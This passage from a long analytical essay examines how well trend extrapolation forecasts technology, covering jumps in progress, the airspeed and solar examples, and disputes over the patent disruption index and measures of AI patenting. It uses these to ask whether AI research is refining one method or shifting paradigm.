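
The h inside the brackets comes from accumulated shocks, and the h²/n comes from misjudging the average yearly change, which adds to the error with every year of the forecast. With five past changes, the typical error ten years ahead is five times the typical error one year ahead. Using sixteen past changes reduces the typical ten-year error to a little over half of what it is with five.

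Farmer and Lafond tested the model against more than 6,000 hindcasts reaching up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because a year of unusually fast or slow progress tends to be followed by another like it. After they adjusted for this, the model matched the data well. Longer histories also gave better forecasts, as one would expect if the underlying trends are fairly stable. Some trends broke, but not so often or so badly that extrapolation became useless.

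The forecasts still have wide margins of error. Nagy and colleagues projected that electricity from home solar panels would cost 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030, with a range from 0.4 to 11 cents. Farmer and Lafond expected solar panels to keep getting about 10% cheaper a year, but gave a 5% chance that the panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. They also found that the faster a technology improves, the more its progress varies from year to year. In their data, DNA sequencing had by far the fastest fall in cost and also the largest yearly shocks. AI is also improving quickly, so forecasts that extend an AI trend should probably allow for larger errors than forecasts of a chemical's price.

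These results are limited evidence against S-curves. None of the six laws that Nagy and colleagues tested has a ceiling, so the study didn't directly compare steady trends with S-curves. Farmer and Lafond's data also contain a hint of leveling off. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, progress was slightly slower than predicted, although few technologies had records long enough to test this.

Selection is a bigger problem. Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 improving technologies using their whole histories, including years after many of the simulated forecasts were made. They dropped 13 others, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster in 1960 might well have expected nuclear power to get cheaper and would have had no way to exclude it. The results therefore apply best to technologies that keep improving, but whether a technology will keep improving is part of what a forecaster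 wants to know. The results also concern cost, and a falling cost per unit doesn't directly show whether a technology will gain an ability it lacks.

### Sudden jumps

Extrapolation can also fail because progress suddenly runs far ahead of the trend. The research group AI Impacts looked for such cases in 38 historical trends, from bridge spans to explosives. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, suppose a trend had been gaining two units a year, and an invention five years after the last data point added 200 units. That is 100 years of progress in 5 years, or a 95-year jump.

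AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated 2020) lists ten events that clearly departed from the earlier trend and were each worth more than a century of progress. Twelve of the 38 trends it examined, or 32%, contained at least one such jump. The researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat their figures as a loose upper bound for technology in general.

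Several of these jumps involved a threshold. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes how aircraft improved for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly far enough. The first plane to cross without stopping, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liners. Similarly, a long-range missile that flies unpowered for most of its journey must travel extremely fast to cross an ocean at all. Grace points out that someone watching rockets improve could have predicted the jump.

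The size of a jump also depends on the trend it is measured against. The steamship Great Eastern, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of British warships. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that allows for this.

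In 2012 a deep learning program called AlexNet won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin and persuaded much of the field to adopt neural networks. AI Impacts found that this was not a ten-year jump compared with the previous two years of the contest, although two years is a short record. It also found no ten-year jump in the strength of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. The shape of a performance curve is therefore weak evidence about whether the method changed, since the largest recent change of method in AI barely affected the curve.

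A lasting change in the rate of progress can matter more than the jump itself. Superconductors conduct electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. The highest temperature at which any known material did this had been rising by 0.41 degrees Celsius a year before 1987, but rose by 5.7 degrees a year after a new compound was discovered that year.

### Airspeed: one trend, several technologies

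The official airspeed record shows how separate technologies, each with its own limit, can produce one long trend, and how such a trend can stop.

| Period | Main technology | Record at start and end (mph) | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 to 1939 | Propellers | 26 to 469 | 14 |
| 1939 to 1955 | Jets replace propellers | 469 to 822 | 22 |
| 1955 to 1965 | Supersonic jets | 822 to 2,070 | 129 |
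| 1965 to 1976 | Supersonic jets | 2,070 to 2,193 | 11 |
| 1976 to 2026 | No new record | 2,193 | 0 |

The top speed of propeller planes with piston engines leveled off, as in an S-curve. A German plane reached 469 mph in 1939, and in 2017 a heavily modified fighter from the Second World War reached only 532 mph. Someone in 1939 would have been right to say that propeller planes were near their limit but badly wrong to conclude the same about aircraft in general, because jets took over before the slowdown in propeller planes could show up in the overall speed record.

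The flight airspeed record rose by an average of 16 mph a year up to 1955, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2 beat the previous record by about 310 mph, equal to 19 years of progress at the old rate, and fast growth continued for about a decade. This was the only jump equal to ten or more years of progress. The arrival of jets had not caused one, and jets had already held the record for more than ten years when the trend visibly changed.

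The trend stopped in 1976, when the Lockheed SR-71 set a record that has stood for 50 years. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* attributes this partly to the limit of that generation of engines and partly to a lack of economic and political will to develop anything better. The second reason seems at least as important. The X-15, a rocket plane launched from a bomber in flight, had already reached 4,519 mph in 1967. Much faster crewed flight was therefore physically possible, but few customers needed an aircraft that could also take off from a runway.

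The airspeed record is a reason not to confuse the future of one AI method with the future of the field. Evidence that language models are leveling off would show that AI is leveling off only if there were also reason to think that nothing would replace them in time. But a steady past trend doesn't guarantee a replacement, because the long rise in airspeed depended on a series of inventions and on people willing to pay for them.

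### Solar power: the plateau that kept moving

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, spent years projecting that yearly solar installations were about to level off. The energy researcher Auke Hoekstra plotted successive editions of the IEA's main scenario against what happened. According to *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, his graph shows that the IEA started each edition from the latest, higher figure and assumed installations would stay at about that level. Instead they kept growing rapidly.

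The 2018 edition went further and projected that new capacity would fall to 90 gigawatts a year by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). In 2025 the world installed 634 gigawatts, seven times the projected figure. pv magazine also reported on a later review of every edition from 1993 to 2022, which found that the IEA had mostly been accurate about total energy demand but had largely underestimated solar power.

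The IEA's error is the one the logistic table would lead us to expect. The curve of total capacity reaches its inflection point when yearly installations stop growing. In edition after edition, the IEA in effect placed that point at the present, when the data could not yet show where it was. Its scenarios are not pure predictions, however, because they show what would follow from particular government policies. Its figures also measure how much solar power people install, not how well solar panels work.

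Astral Codex Ten ranks these projections second in a list of S-curves that people declared too early. The first is a curve fitted in early 2026 to AI time horizons, the length of tasks that models can complete.

The slowdown finally came in 2026, with the IEA expecting 547 gigawatts of new solar capacity, 14% less than in 2025 and the first fall in over a decade (Øvrebø, 2026, *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*). The main cause is new rules in China that force solar producers to sell their electricity on the open market at far lower prices. BloombergNEF, a research company, expects 37% fewer installations there. Several other large markets are also becoming saturated, and solar plants in them have to shut down for more hours to avoid overloading the grid.

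This could be the inflection point. The IEA and BloombergNEF both expect growth to resume in 2027, but they forecast only about 632 and 658 gigawatts a year, respectively, by 2030, close to the 2025 level. The fall surprised forecasters despite years of early warnings. As late as August 2026, BloombergNEF expected 649 gigawatts for the year, and it has since cut that forecast to 556. The graph of past installations contained no sign of a change in Chinese electricity pricing, although someone who followed Chinese energy policy could have anticipated trouble.

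### When someone can call a limit in advance

Astral Codex Ten argues that the best way to predict when a trend will bend is to understand the process behind it. For an epidemic, that means knowing how fast the disease spreads and how many people can still catch it. Someone without such knowledge has to fall back on a rule such as Lindy's law and expect the process to last about as long again as it already has.

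By the late 1920s, aerodynamic theory suggested that aircraft could fly much faster than they did and that propellers would work poorly at those speeds. The inventors of the jet engine began work while propeller planes were still breaking records. In a 1980 book on the origins of the turbojet, the historian Edward Constant called this kind of problem a presumptive anomaly, a failure that science predicts before engineers run into it.

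Understanding one mechanism is not enough to predict a technology's limits if another mechanism can do the same job. In 1957 physicists developed a successful theory of superconductivity, which researchers took to rule out superconductors above about 30 degrees Celsius above absolute zero. Grace recounts that in 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature, and a year later another that did so at more than 90 degrees above absolute zero. The theory had explained the superconductors known in 1957, but the supposed limit did not apply to the new materials.

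The best-understood limits on AI progress are on its inputs. Data centers take years to plan and build, so analysts can estimate future computing power from the supply of chips, electricity and money. A shortage of any of these could slow progress within a few years, but it would not show that the method had reached its limits, and more efficient training could partly make up for it.

The scaling law also contains a limit of the method itself, the floor E, below which no amount of computation can bring the loss. Researchers usually estimate E by fitting a curve to training results, so the estimate has some of the same weaknesses as a ceiling fitted to an S-curve. Even an exact value would only limit how well a model can predict text, and nobody can yet reliably translate that into a limit on abilities.

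## Patent citations and whether new AI inventions displace older ones

Patent citations are more direct evidence than performance curves of whether a method has changed, because inventors tend to stop citing inventions that a newer one has displaced. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith turned this idea into a score, called the disruption index or CD index, in their 2017 article "A Dynamic Network Measure of Technological Change".

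### How the index works

A patent's predecessors are the earlier patents it cites. To score the patent, a researcher looks at later patents, usually those from the next five years, and counts three groups:

- Ni is the number that cite the patent but none of its predecessors.
- Nj is the number that cite both the patent and at least one predecessor.
- Nk is the number that cite at least one predecessor but not the patent.

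The index is

CD = (Ni − Nj) / (Ni + Nj + Nk)

A patent scores 1 if every later patent in the count cites it but none of its predecessors, and −1 if every one cites it together with a predecessor. Researchers call patents with scores near 1 disruptive and those with scores near −1 consolidating.

Suppose the three counts are 10, 4 and 6. The index is (10 − 4)/20 = 0.30. Then suppose one of the predecessors turns out to be useful for something else, so that 86 later patents, instead of 6, cite only the predecessors. The index drops to 6/100 = 0.06, although the invention has not changed and the same 14 patents cite it in the same way.

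Splitting the formula in two makes it easier to see what happened:

CD = (Ni − Nj)/(Ni + Nj) × (Ni + Nj)/(Ni + Nj + Nk)

Only the left factor measures displacement in the ordinary sense, which is how far later patents that cite the invention bypass its predecessors. It is 6/14, or 0.43, in both cases. The right factor is the share of later patents in the count that cite the invention, and it falls from 70% to 14%.

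In practice, Nk is much larger than Ni and Nj. *Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?* (Ashouri, Hajikhani and colleagues, 2026) reports average counts of 1.9 for Ni, 1.5 for Nj and 158 for Nk across 4.7 million US patents granted between 1982 and mid-2015. A patent with exactly those counts would score 0.003.

Some researchers therefore use only the left factor, which leaves out Nk. But this can make a minor offshoot of a very important patent look as disruptive as an invention that took over its field. Nearly a third of the patents in Ashouri and colleagues' data score at least 0.90 on this version, compared with 4% on the original.

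The index agrees fairly well with expert opinion, at least about scientific papers. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Innovation by Displacement*, used a survey in which 20 researchers named 190 papers that had either departed from earlier work or developed it. The papers that departed from earlier work had an average index of 0.21, and those that developed it had an average of −0.011. If one paper of each kind were picked at random, the one that departed from earlier work would have the higher index about 83% of the time. The researchers named papers they remembered as clear cases, so the index probably does worse on ordinary ones.

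The measure also misses some obvious cases of displacement. Kodak's patent on an early digital camera scores only 0.03, even though digital cameras largely replaced film. Funk and Owen-Smith's explanation was that no single patent covered digital photography. The same could easily be true of deep learning, which combined network designs, training methods and ways of using graphics chips that many people developed over decades.

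### What happened to AI patents

The main study of AI patents is Likun Cao and Xintong Cai's "Decreasing disruption and increasing concentration of artificial intelligence" (*Minds and Machines*, 2026), which covers US patents from 1976 to 2020. Its main result is "a noticeable decline over the past two decades" in the disruptiveness of nearly all subcategories of AI, as quoted in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an inventory of 105 studies. Cao and Cai conclude that AI has "entered the track of consolidation."

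The decline appears in nearly all subcategories, which suggests that it isn't just the result of a shift in patenting from more disruptive kinds of AI to less disruptive kinds. The result fits Dosi's description of a trajectory, on which engineers build each solution on the last. It depends to some extent on what counts as an AI patent. *Measuring artificial intelligence* reports that four common definitions agree on only 1.4% of the patents that at least one of them includes.

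Independent evidence supports the other claim in Cao and Cai's title, that concentration is increasing. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026) reports that the top 1% of patent owners held a steadily rising share of US AI patents from the early 1990s until the mid-2010s, when the share peaked at just over 50%. Concentration in other patents stayed fairly stable. The rise doesn't mean that the same few companies took over, because the top 1% includes more owners as more organizations hold patents. Its share eventually exceeded that of the ten largest owners. In China, the top 1% gained share while the ten largest owners lost it.

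Concentration and consolidation could be connected. In Tushman and Anderson's study of older industries, established firms tended to introduce the breakthroughs that preserved existing skills. In a working paper, Richard Bräuer fitted an economic model to worldwide patent data and attributed 52% of the decline in disruptive innovation up to 2010 to firms deliberately preventing it. If something similar happened in AI, a falling index would reflect what large companies chose to develop, even though better methods might have been available. Consolidation could also cause concentration, because a settled method that rewards large investments in data and computing will favor large companies.

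Some studies use "disruptive" in a purely relative sense. *The Potential Impact of Disruptive AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (2025), for example, labels the top quarter of AI patents by CD index disruptive and the bottom quarter consolidating. By this definition, a quarter of the patents would count as disruptive even if all of them were small refinements.

### The same decline almost everywhere

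In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that science and technology as a whole were becoming less disruptive. The average disruption index fell both for 45 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and for 3.9 million US patents from 1976 to 2010. They found similar declines in four other collections of papers and with measures based on the documents' wording.

AI may simply have followed this general trend. Wu and colleagues list a study of 3.4 million US patents in which the average index fell in every field between 1980 and 2010, by between 79% and nearly 100%. A decline in AI was therefore to be expected from the general trend alone. It is evidence about AI in particular only if it is steeper than the decline in comparable patents from the same years.

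In the inventory, disruption also varies with a field's age. The most disruptive 3D printing patents came early in that technology's history, and a study of 175 research fields found disruption highest while a field was forming. When researchers applied a version of the index to mobile phones, using shared components in place of citations, each of the four companies they examined had its highest scores in its first product lines. If AI follows this pattern, the decline in disruption among AI patents would be a sign of a maturing technology. That is compatible with refinement, but also with the years after a new paradigm arrives, when many people work out its consequences.

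Wu and colleagues present the 105 studies as strong evidence for a general decline, and most of them do report one. But many of the studies are not independent of each other, because they apply the same formula to overlapping databases. A flaw in the formula or the data could affect dozens of them. Three of the inventory's five authors also wrote the 2023 *Nature* article, and the team found studies mainly by searching for works that cited that article or three related ones.

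Evidence that doesn't use citations is more helpful. One study of the wording of US patents found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. James Bessen found that a leading US company's chance of losing its place to a rival had fallen by more than half since the late 1990s. But another text-based measure of breakthrough patents rose and fell with the economy while the citation index declined steadily. The decline is probably real in some form, but its size depends a lot on the measure.

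### Missing citations

Vincent Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that gaps in the databases had produced the decline. If a record lists no predecessors, Nj and Nk are both zero, so the work gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. When such records become rarer, the average falls even if researchers behave as before. Holst and colleagues checked 100 papers that their database listed as having no references and found that 93 actually had some.

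Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that this database was unusually bad. Its works without references included 456 *For Dummies* guides and the children's book *The Cat in the Hat Comes Back*. They then reanalyzed the original data using Holst and colleagues' statistical adjustment for works without references. The index for patents still fell by 0.155 between 1980 and 2010, slightly more than the gap between an average patent and a group of 37 landmark patents.

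The children's books are relevant only to the dispute about papers. For patents, the important part of the reply is the adjusted result, which deals only with patents that have no recorded predecessors. It does not address patents with partly missing records, such as one that has lost eight of its ten predecessors.

This gap in the reply matters because, as Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023) pointed out in *Is there a secular decline in disruptive patents?*, the *Nature* analysis also left out all citations to patents from before 1976. A 1980 patent that built mostly on work from the 1960s would seem to have hardly any predecessors, while a 2010 patent would keep nearly all of its predecessors.

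As a first example, suppose one of the four patents that cite both the invention and a predecessor loses its link to the predecessor. It now counts as citing only the invention, so the counts become 11, 3 and 6, and the index rises from 0.30 to 0.40. This single error adds two to the numerator because it removes a patent from Nj and adds one to Ni.

Macher and colleagues calculated that the 1976 cutoff explains 88% of the fall in the average patent's index between 1980 and 2010. According to Wu and colleagues' summary, a smaller decline remains after the corrections. I find Macher and colleagues' objection to the 2023 result for patents the most convincing because they identify a specific omission and measure its effect.

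This problem affects Cao and Cai's result less, because the decline they describe took place in the last two decades of their data, when new AI patents would rarely have cited anything from before 1976. A different correction by Macher and colleagues matters more for those years. Since 2001 the US patent office has published most applications before deciding on them, and inventors can cite the application instead of the granted patent. An analysis that counts only citations to granted patents misses these citations. Missing a patent's citation to a predecessor usually raises its score, while missing a later patent's citation to it usually lowers its score.

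Patent data from a single country have similar gaps. Rutzer, Filimonovic and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Measuring Disruptive Innovation Across Countries*, found that US data alone make American inventors look less disruptive than those of Japan, South Korea, China and every major European country. The US data contain too few links to earlier foreign patents, so foreign inventions appear to build on little earlier work. Adding citations from other patent offices put the United States ahead of the major European countries and greatly reduced the Asian countries' lead.

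For AI, this bias probably makes any measured decline smaller. If foreign inventors obtained a growing share of US AI patents, their inflated scores would have raised the average over time. The bias also makes US citations alone an unreliable basis for comparing the disruptiveness of American and Chinese AI.

### Longer reference lists and crowded fields

Alexander Petersen and colleagues raised a different objection based on citation inflation, the growth in the number of references authors list. A longer list is more likely to include both a recent work and its predecessors, even if the author relied only on the recent one. In the example, if three of the ten patents that cite only the invention add a predecessor for thoroughness, the counts become 7, 7 and 6, and the index falls from 0.30 to zero.

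In a 2024 article, Petersen and colleagues built a computer model in which citation inflation produced a decline like the real one. The following year they examined 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015 and found that, after statistical controls, the trend was no larger than noise. Wu and colleagues reply that the steepest decline for papers came before 1990, and that the study excluded papers with fewer than 10 references or more than 1,000 citations, which may have removed many disruptive ones. Another group analyzed 114 million papers, checked for citation inflation, and still found a decline.

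Shuffling the citations helps to separate these explanations. The shuffle changes which works cite which, but keeps the number of citations that each work makes and receives. If the index also falls in the shuffled data, changes in the number of citations could be causing the fall. Holst and colleagues found that it did fall. Park and colleagues responded that shuffling leaves Nk almost unchanged, so any trend that comes from Nk will appear in both datasets. When they removed Nk from the formula, the index declined in the real data and stayed flat in the shuffled data.

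This is a good defense of the claim that later work increasingly cites old and new patents together. It also implies that some of the fall in the standard index comes from Nk, which can grow without any change in how people use an invention. The problem is likely to be worse in a crowded field, where hundreds of inventors build on the same few patents at once and each new patent's Nk includes hundreds of others. *AI Patents in the United States and China* documents rapid growth in AI patenting in both countries, so crowding could explain part of the decline that Cao and Cai found.

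### The average and the exceptions

Macher and colleagues also found that the number of highly disruptive US patents has increased since 1980, particularly since 2008. According to Wu and colleagues, the rebound was strongest in information technology, which includes most of AI. These results and Cao and Cai's can both be true, although they seem to conflict. If a field goes from 100 highly disruptive patents among 1,000 to 200 among 10,000, the number doubles while the share falls from 10% to 2%, and the average index probably falls too.

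The *Nature* article also reported that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents had stayed about the same. Li and colleagues found the same for papers between 1965 and 2020. Much of the decline in average disruptiveness therefore seems to come from growth in the amount of work that builds on earlier work.

The number of highly disruptive inventions is more useful for detecting a change of paradigm than the average index. A new paradigm may need only a few inventions that displace the old ones, and those few barely change an average taken over thousands of minor patents. A single patent with an index of 1 raises the average of 10,000 patents by only about 0.0001.

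Counting high scores is also problematic, because most patents with perfect scores are obscure. In Ashouri and colleagues' data, 53% of the patents with an index of exactly 1 had only one citation, and another 23% had two. A patent with a single citation, whose predecessors are no longer cited, has not displaced anything important.

### A stricter test for paradigm shifts

Ashouri and colleagues propose looking for discoveries that meet three conditions together. A discovery should have a large impact, which they measure by citations in the first five years. It should be novel, which they measure by new combinations of keywords in the patent. And it should displace earlier work, which they measure with the CD index. They convert each measure to a percentile within the patent's industry and combine the results:

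score = (a₁x^s + a₂y^s + a₃z^s)^(1/s)

Here x, y and z are the three percentiles, written as numbers between 0 and 1, and the a's are weights that add up to 1. The exponent s determines how much a high percentile can make up for a low one. If s is 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted average, so high impact can compensate for little novelty. As s becomes more negative, the score gets closer to the lowest of the three percentiles.

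To find s, they compared a random sample of patents with 105 patents behind inventions in the US National Inventors Hall of Fame. The best-fitting value was so strongly negative that they could replace the formula with the minimum, which means a discovery is only as paradigm-shifting as its weakest quality. The table gives some of their examples.

| Patent | CD index | Impact percentile | Novelty percentile | Displacement percentile | Score |
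|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television system that works with existing receivers | 0.47 | 92 | 97 | 94 | 0.92 |
| PageRank, the basis of Google's search engine | 0.16 | 98 | 93 | 89 | 0.89 |
| Polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA | 1.00 | 99 | 81 | 97 | 0.81 |
| Kodak's early digital camera | 0.03 | 98 | 90 | 65 | 0.65 |
| "Lab on a chip" for chemical analysis | −0.03 | over 99 | 57 | 13 | 0.13 |

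Raw index scores can mislead because most patents score close to zero. PageRank's 0.16 looks low, but its percentile places it in about the top 11% of its industry. The citation minimum also removes obscure patents with perfect scores. Only 0.2% of all patents reach 0.90, and all of those have at least five citations.

Some of the ranking's results are still hard to accept. A little-known television patent passes the strict threshold of 0.90, while PageRank and the polymerase chain reaction, which transformed biology, do not. The Hall of Fame is also an imperfect standard, since its judges choose inventions for their benefit to society as well as their effect on a field. On average, they honored an invention about 20 years after its patent, when its success was well known.

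Among patents granted from 1982 to 1990, those with the highest scores on this measure were the most likely to become very highly cited by 2015, even after Ashouri and colleagues excluded the citations used to calculate the scores. The score is therefore a reasonable early sign of lasting influence, though it doesn't establish that the influential patents changed a paradigm.

Average scores fell in every industry between 1982 and 2015, including computers and communications, and the share of patents scoring above 0.90 also fell. Ashouri and colleagues decline to draw strong conclusions from this because of the dispute over missing citations. Their score includes the CD index, so it has the same problem.

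### Novelty and displacement are different things

Li and colleagues studied 41 million papers published since 1965 and found that more novel papers tended to displace earlier work less, as measured by their disruption scores. They measured a paper's novelty by how unusual the combination of journals it cited was. The pattern held across broad areas of research, periods and team sizes.

They also compared the versions of 2,461 papers that existed in two forms, such as a conference paper and a later journal article. When the later version cited a more unusual mix of journals, its disruption score tended to be lower. This makes it less likely that the overall pattern simply reflects differences between adventurous and conventional scientists.

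Their explanation is that a new idea displaces an old one by doing the same job better. Combining a television with a microwave oven would be novel, but people would still want ordinary televisions and microwaves. Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation cited the standard works in mathematical logic, so it would look conventional on the novelty measure. But it scores 0.71 on disruption because later researchers cited Turing without citing the work he had built on.

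Their example from AI is the transformer, which displaced the long short-term memory network, a kind of recurrent network. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer scores 0.46, well inside the top 1% of papers. The transformer did the same job as its predecessor, and because it mostly rearranged familiar parts, a search for unusual combinations of ideas might have missed it.

These findings suggest that Ashouri and colleagues' rule, which requires both novelty and displacement, could exclude an invention like Turing's, whose sources were conventional. However, the two studies measure novelty differently. Among patents, Ashouri and colleagues found almost no correlation between new keyword combinations and the CD index, so the conflict that Li and colleagues found in papers may not hold for patents. It is safest to report novelty and displacement separately and not to treat a lack of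 novelty as evidence against a change of method.

### What a falling index can show about refinement

The transformer's high score shows that an invention can displace older ones without changing the paradigm. By the four tests applied earlier, the transformer was only a new dominant design within deep learning. The index measures whether one design replaced another, but not how fundamental the change was. A high score is therefore a reason to look more closely at an invention by examining what engineers had to relearn.

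A low score is also a poor guide to the size of an advance. Suppose someone patented the training method behind a reasoning model. Later inventors would have good reason to cite that patent alongside patents on the transformer, because reasoning models still use transformers. The patent could then have a negative index even if the method produced a large jump in ability. A falling index can support the claim that inventors are refining a shared method, but it doesn't show whether those refinements solved a core problem.

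Even the support for refinement is weaker than it seems, because the average index for AI patents was falling during the field's clearest recent change of paradigm. Deep learning took hold around 2012, in the middle of the two decades over which Cao and Cai found a decline. The important steps may have appeared in papers and open software instead of patents, and the disruptiveness of AI papers did turn upward after 2014. The growing number of routine patents may also have hidden important steps in the average. A forecaster who saw the falling average in 2012 and concluded that AI had settled into refinement would have been wrong.

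The same data could provide better evidence. Researchers could report the index's two factors separately, which would show whether AI inventors cite old and new patents together more often or whether the field has just become crowded. They could also compare AI patents with other computing patents from the same year, include foreign citations and citations to applications, and count the highly disruptive patents that also have many citations. If a decline still appeared after these checks, it would be good evidence that AI invention had become more cumulative up to the end of the data.

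That date is a serious limit because patents granted by 2020 mostly describe inventions from 2018 or earlier. The patent office usually takes about two years to examine an application, and calculating the index then requires about five years of later citations. Without citations after 2020, the last patents with a full five-year record date from 2015, two years before the transformer. Even with later citations, data on patents granted up to 2020 would include almost nothing about ChatGPT's training on human feedback and nothing about reasoning models. An inventor who applied for a patent on a reasoning model in 2024 might receive it in 2026, and researchers could calculate its five-year index in 2031.

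## The spread of AI patents and the variety of AI research

Patents also show who is inventing and in which industries, and researchers can count them without waiting five years for citations. In earlier technological revolutions, such as mass production and computing, invention in the new technology sped up, spread from one industry to many, attracted new companies and led to further inventions. Damioli, Van Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Is artificial intelligence leading to a new technological paradigm?*, looked for these features in AI patents from 2000 to 2016.

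### Signs of a technological revolution

Damioli and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of patents worldwide for AI keywords and matched the patents they found to company records. They counted patent families, groups of applications that cover the same invention, often in several countries. Their data contain 101,594 AI families from 23,915 companies, universities and other applicants. The table gives the main results, using figures from the working-paper version, *Is Artificial Intelligence Generating a New Paradigm?* (2024).

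| Feature | Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | AI patent families per year, 2000 and 2016 | 2,372 | 14,205 |
| Spread | Share from core computing and communications industries, early 2000s and mid-2010s | about 50% | about 35% |
| Spread | Share from other service industries, early 2000s and 2016 | about 12% | 36% |
| New entrants | Share of each year's applicants that had not patented AI before, mid-2000s and mid-2010s | just over 55% | almost 70% |
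| New entrants | Average age of an applicant at its first AI patent, 2006 and 2016 | 19 years | 12 years |
| Competition | Share held by the 50 largest applicants, early 2000s and mid-2010s | about 50% | below 30% |
| Follow-on invention | Other patent families per applicant, in the three years before and after its first AI patent | 24.4 | 43.6 |

Between 2000–2005 and 2011–2016, the number of AI patent families rose by 276%, while the same applicants' other patents rose by only 15%.

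The evidence of spread is a little weaker than it looks because it records the applicant's industry, not the industry that uses the invention. For example, the share from education rose from 3% to 8%, but this mostly means that universities were patenting more AI, not that AI was spreading into teaching.

The result for follow-on invention is the least convincing. Applicants' other patents rose by 79% after their first AI patent, compared with 6% over a typical three-year period in the whole sample. But a company may well file its first AI patent because it is expanding its research overall, and then its other patents would have increased anyway. Damioli and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't allow a proper comparison with similar applicants that stayed out of AI. About 80% of the additional patents came from the 10% of applicants that had already patented the most.

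The falling share of the 50 largest applicants seems to contradict the rising concentration of US AI patents described earlier. The two trends differ partly because the number of applicants per year grew from 804 in 2000 to 5,531 in 2016, so the largest 50 went from being the top 6% of applicants to the top 1%. The company records also underrepresent American applicants.

Damioli and colleagues also found more turnover among applicants for AI patents than among other applicants. They correlated each year's ranking of applicants with the previous year's. The correlation is 1 if the order stays the same and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. It fell from about 0.3 to less than 0.1 for AI patents but stayed near 0.85 for other patents. Most applicants filed only a few AI patents a year, so one extra patent could move an applicant far up the ranking. However, the correlation also fell among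 the top 50, where this is less of a problem.

### A new paradigm for the economy or for research

The working paper concluded that AI may produce a new paradigm. The published article added a second possibility, "a major radical transformation within the ICT paradigm" (ICT is information and communication technology). Dosi and Nelson reserve "radical" for changes of paradigm, but Damioli and colleagues allow for occasional radical innovations within one.

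They have good reasons to hedge. AI runs on digital hardware and networks, and earlier research found that companies with ICT patents were more likely to go on to patent AI. Their data also end in 2016, and they accept that new paradigms are hard to identify until long afterwards. They also argue that new paradigms require engineers to unlearn established solutions, but they could not measure this directly and used the applicants' industries as a substitute.

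Even without the hedge, their conclusion would be about the economy. If a bank, a hospital and a tractor maker each patent a product that uses the same kind of neural network, the measures of growth, spread and entry all rise, although nobody has changed how neural networks work. AI research did change paradigm during the years that Damioli and colleagues studied, when deep learning displaced older methods, but their indicators don't distinguish deep learning patents from other AI patents. The study is therefore evidence that AI is a new paradigm for the economy, but not that AI research has changed paradigm.

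### What counts as an AI patent

The results also depend on how researchers identify AI patents. *Measuring artificial intelligence* compared four methods on US patents from 1990 to 2019, including one from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for intellectual property.

| Definition | Patents selected |
|---|---|
| Keywords about neural networks, robotics and language processing | 54,000 |
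| Citations to scientific work on AI | 178,000 |
| WIPO's classification of AI hardware and software | 159,000 |
| The US patent office's classification, which includes inventions that use AI | 595,000 |
| At least one of the four | 732,000 |
| All four | about 10,000 |

The 1.4% agreement mentioned earlier comes from the last two rows. It is low partly because the keyword definition is narrow. Even if all 54,000 keyword patents had met the other three definitions, agreement would have been only about 7%. But fewer than one in five did, so the low figure also reflects real differences between the definitions of AI.

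The four definitions also give different trends. AI patenting slowed in the last years of the data under the patent office's definition and the one that uses scientific citations, but accelerated under the other two. Patents under all four fit the description of AI as a general-purpose technology, so the broad finding that AI is spreading doesn't depend on the definition, though the size of the effect does. Keyword patents showed the fastest growth, the widest range of uses and the least concentration among firms. Damioli and colleagues used a keyword search, which probably made AI look more like a technological revolution than another method would have.

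The patent office's dataset also misclassifies many patents. *AI Patents in the United States and China* reports that only 40.5% of the patents the office's program labels as AI are about AI, and that the program finds only 37.5% of the true AI patents. For every 1,000 patents it labels as AI, about 595 labels are wrong, and it misses about 675 other patents that are about AI. Its overall accuracy is still about 87%, because most patents have nothing to do with AI and are easy to classify correctly. The office later updated the dataset but did not publish the same scores for the new version.

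The office's program was a long short-term memory network, an older design that the transformer displaced. The researchers replaced it with a transformer trained on patent text. The new program found 91.3% of the true AI patents, and 97.0% of the patents it labeled as AI were AI patents. These scores come from patents that the office had labeled by hand as clear examples of AI or not AI, so the program may do worse on borderline cases. In its favor, the patents that only the new program labels as AI are closer in citations and vocabulary to undisputed AI patents than those that only the old program labels as AI.

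Stanford SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents* reports that AI made up about 20% of US patents in 2023, up from 15% in 2014, under the new classification. With a share that large, most AI patents probably apply AI rather than improve its underlying methods. Such counts are therefore much better evidence of how widely companies use AI than of whether its methods have changed.

### What patents leave out

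Even a perfect classification would include only what people chose to patent. AI researchers often publish a new algorithm or release the code without applying for a patent. Companies can also keep a method secret, whereas a patent would require them to describe it in public. A training method used inside a developer's own data center is harder for competitors to work out than the design of a machine they can buy and take apart.

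Patent law also skews patent data toward applications. The United States and Europe do not grant patents on mathematical methods as such, so applicants usually have to connect an algorithm to a technical use. A better general method for training neural networks may therefore appear in fewer patents than a system that uses a network to inspect car parts.

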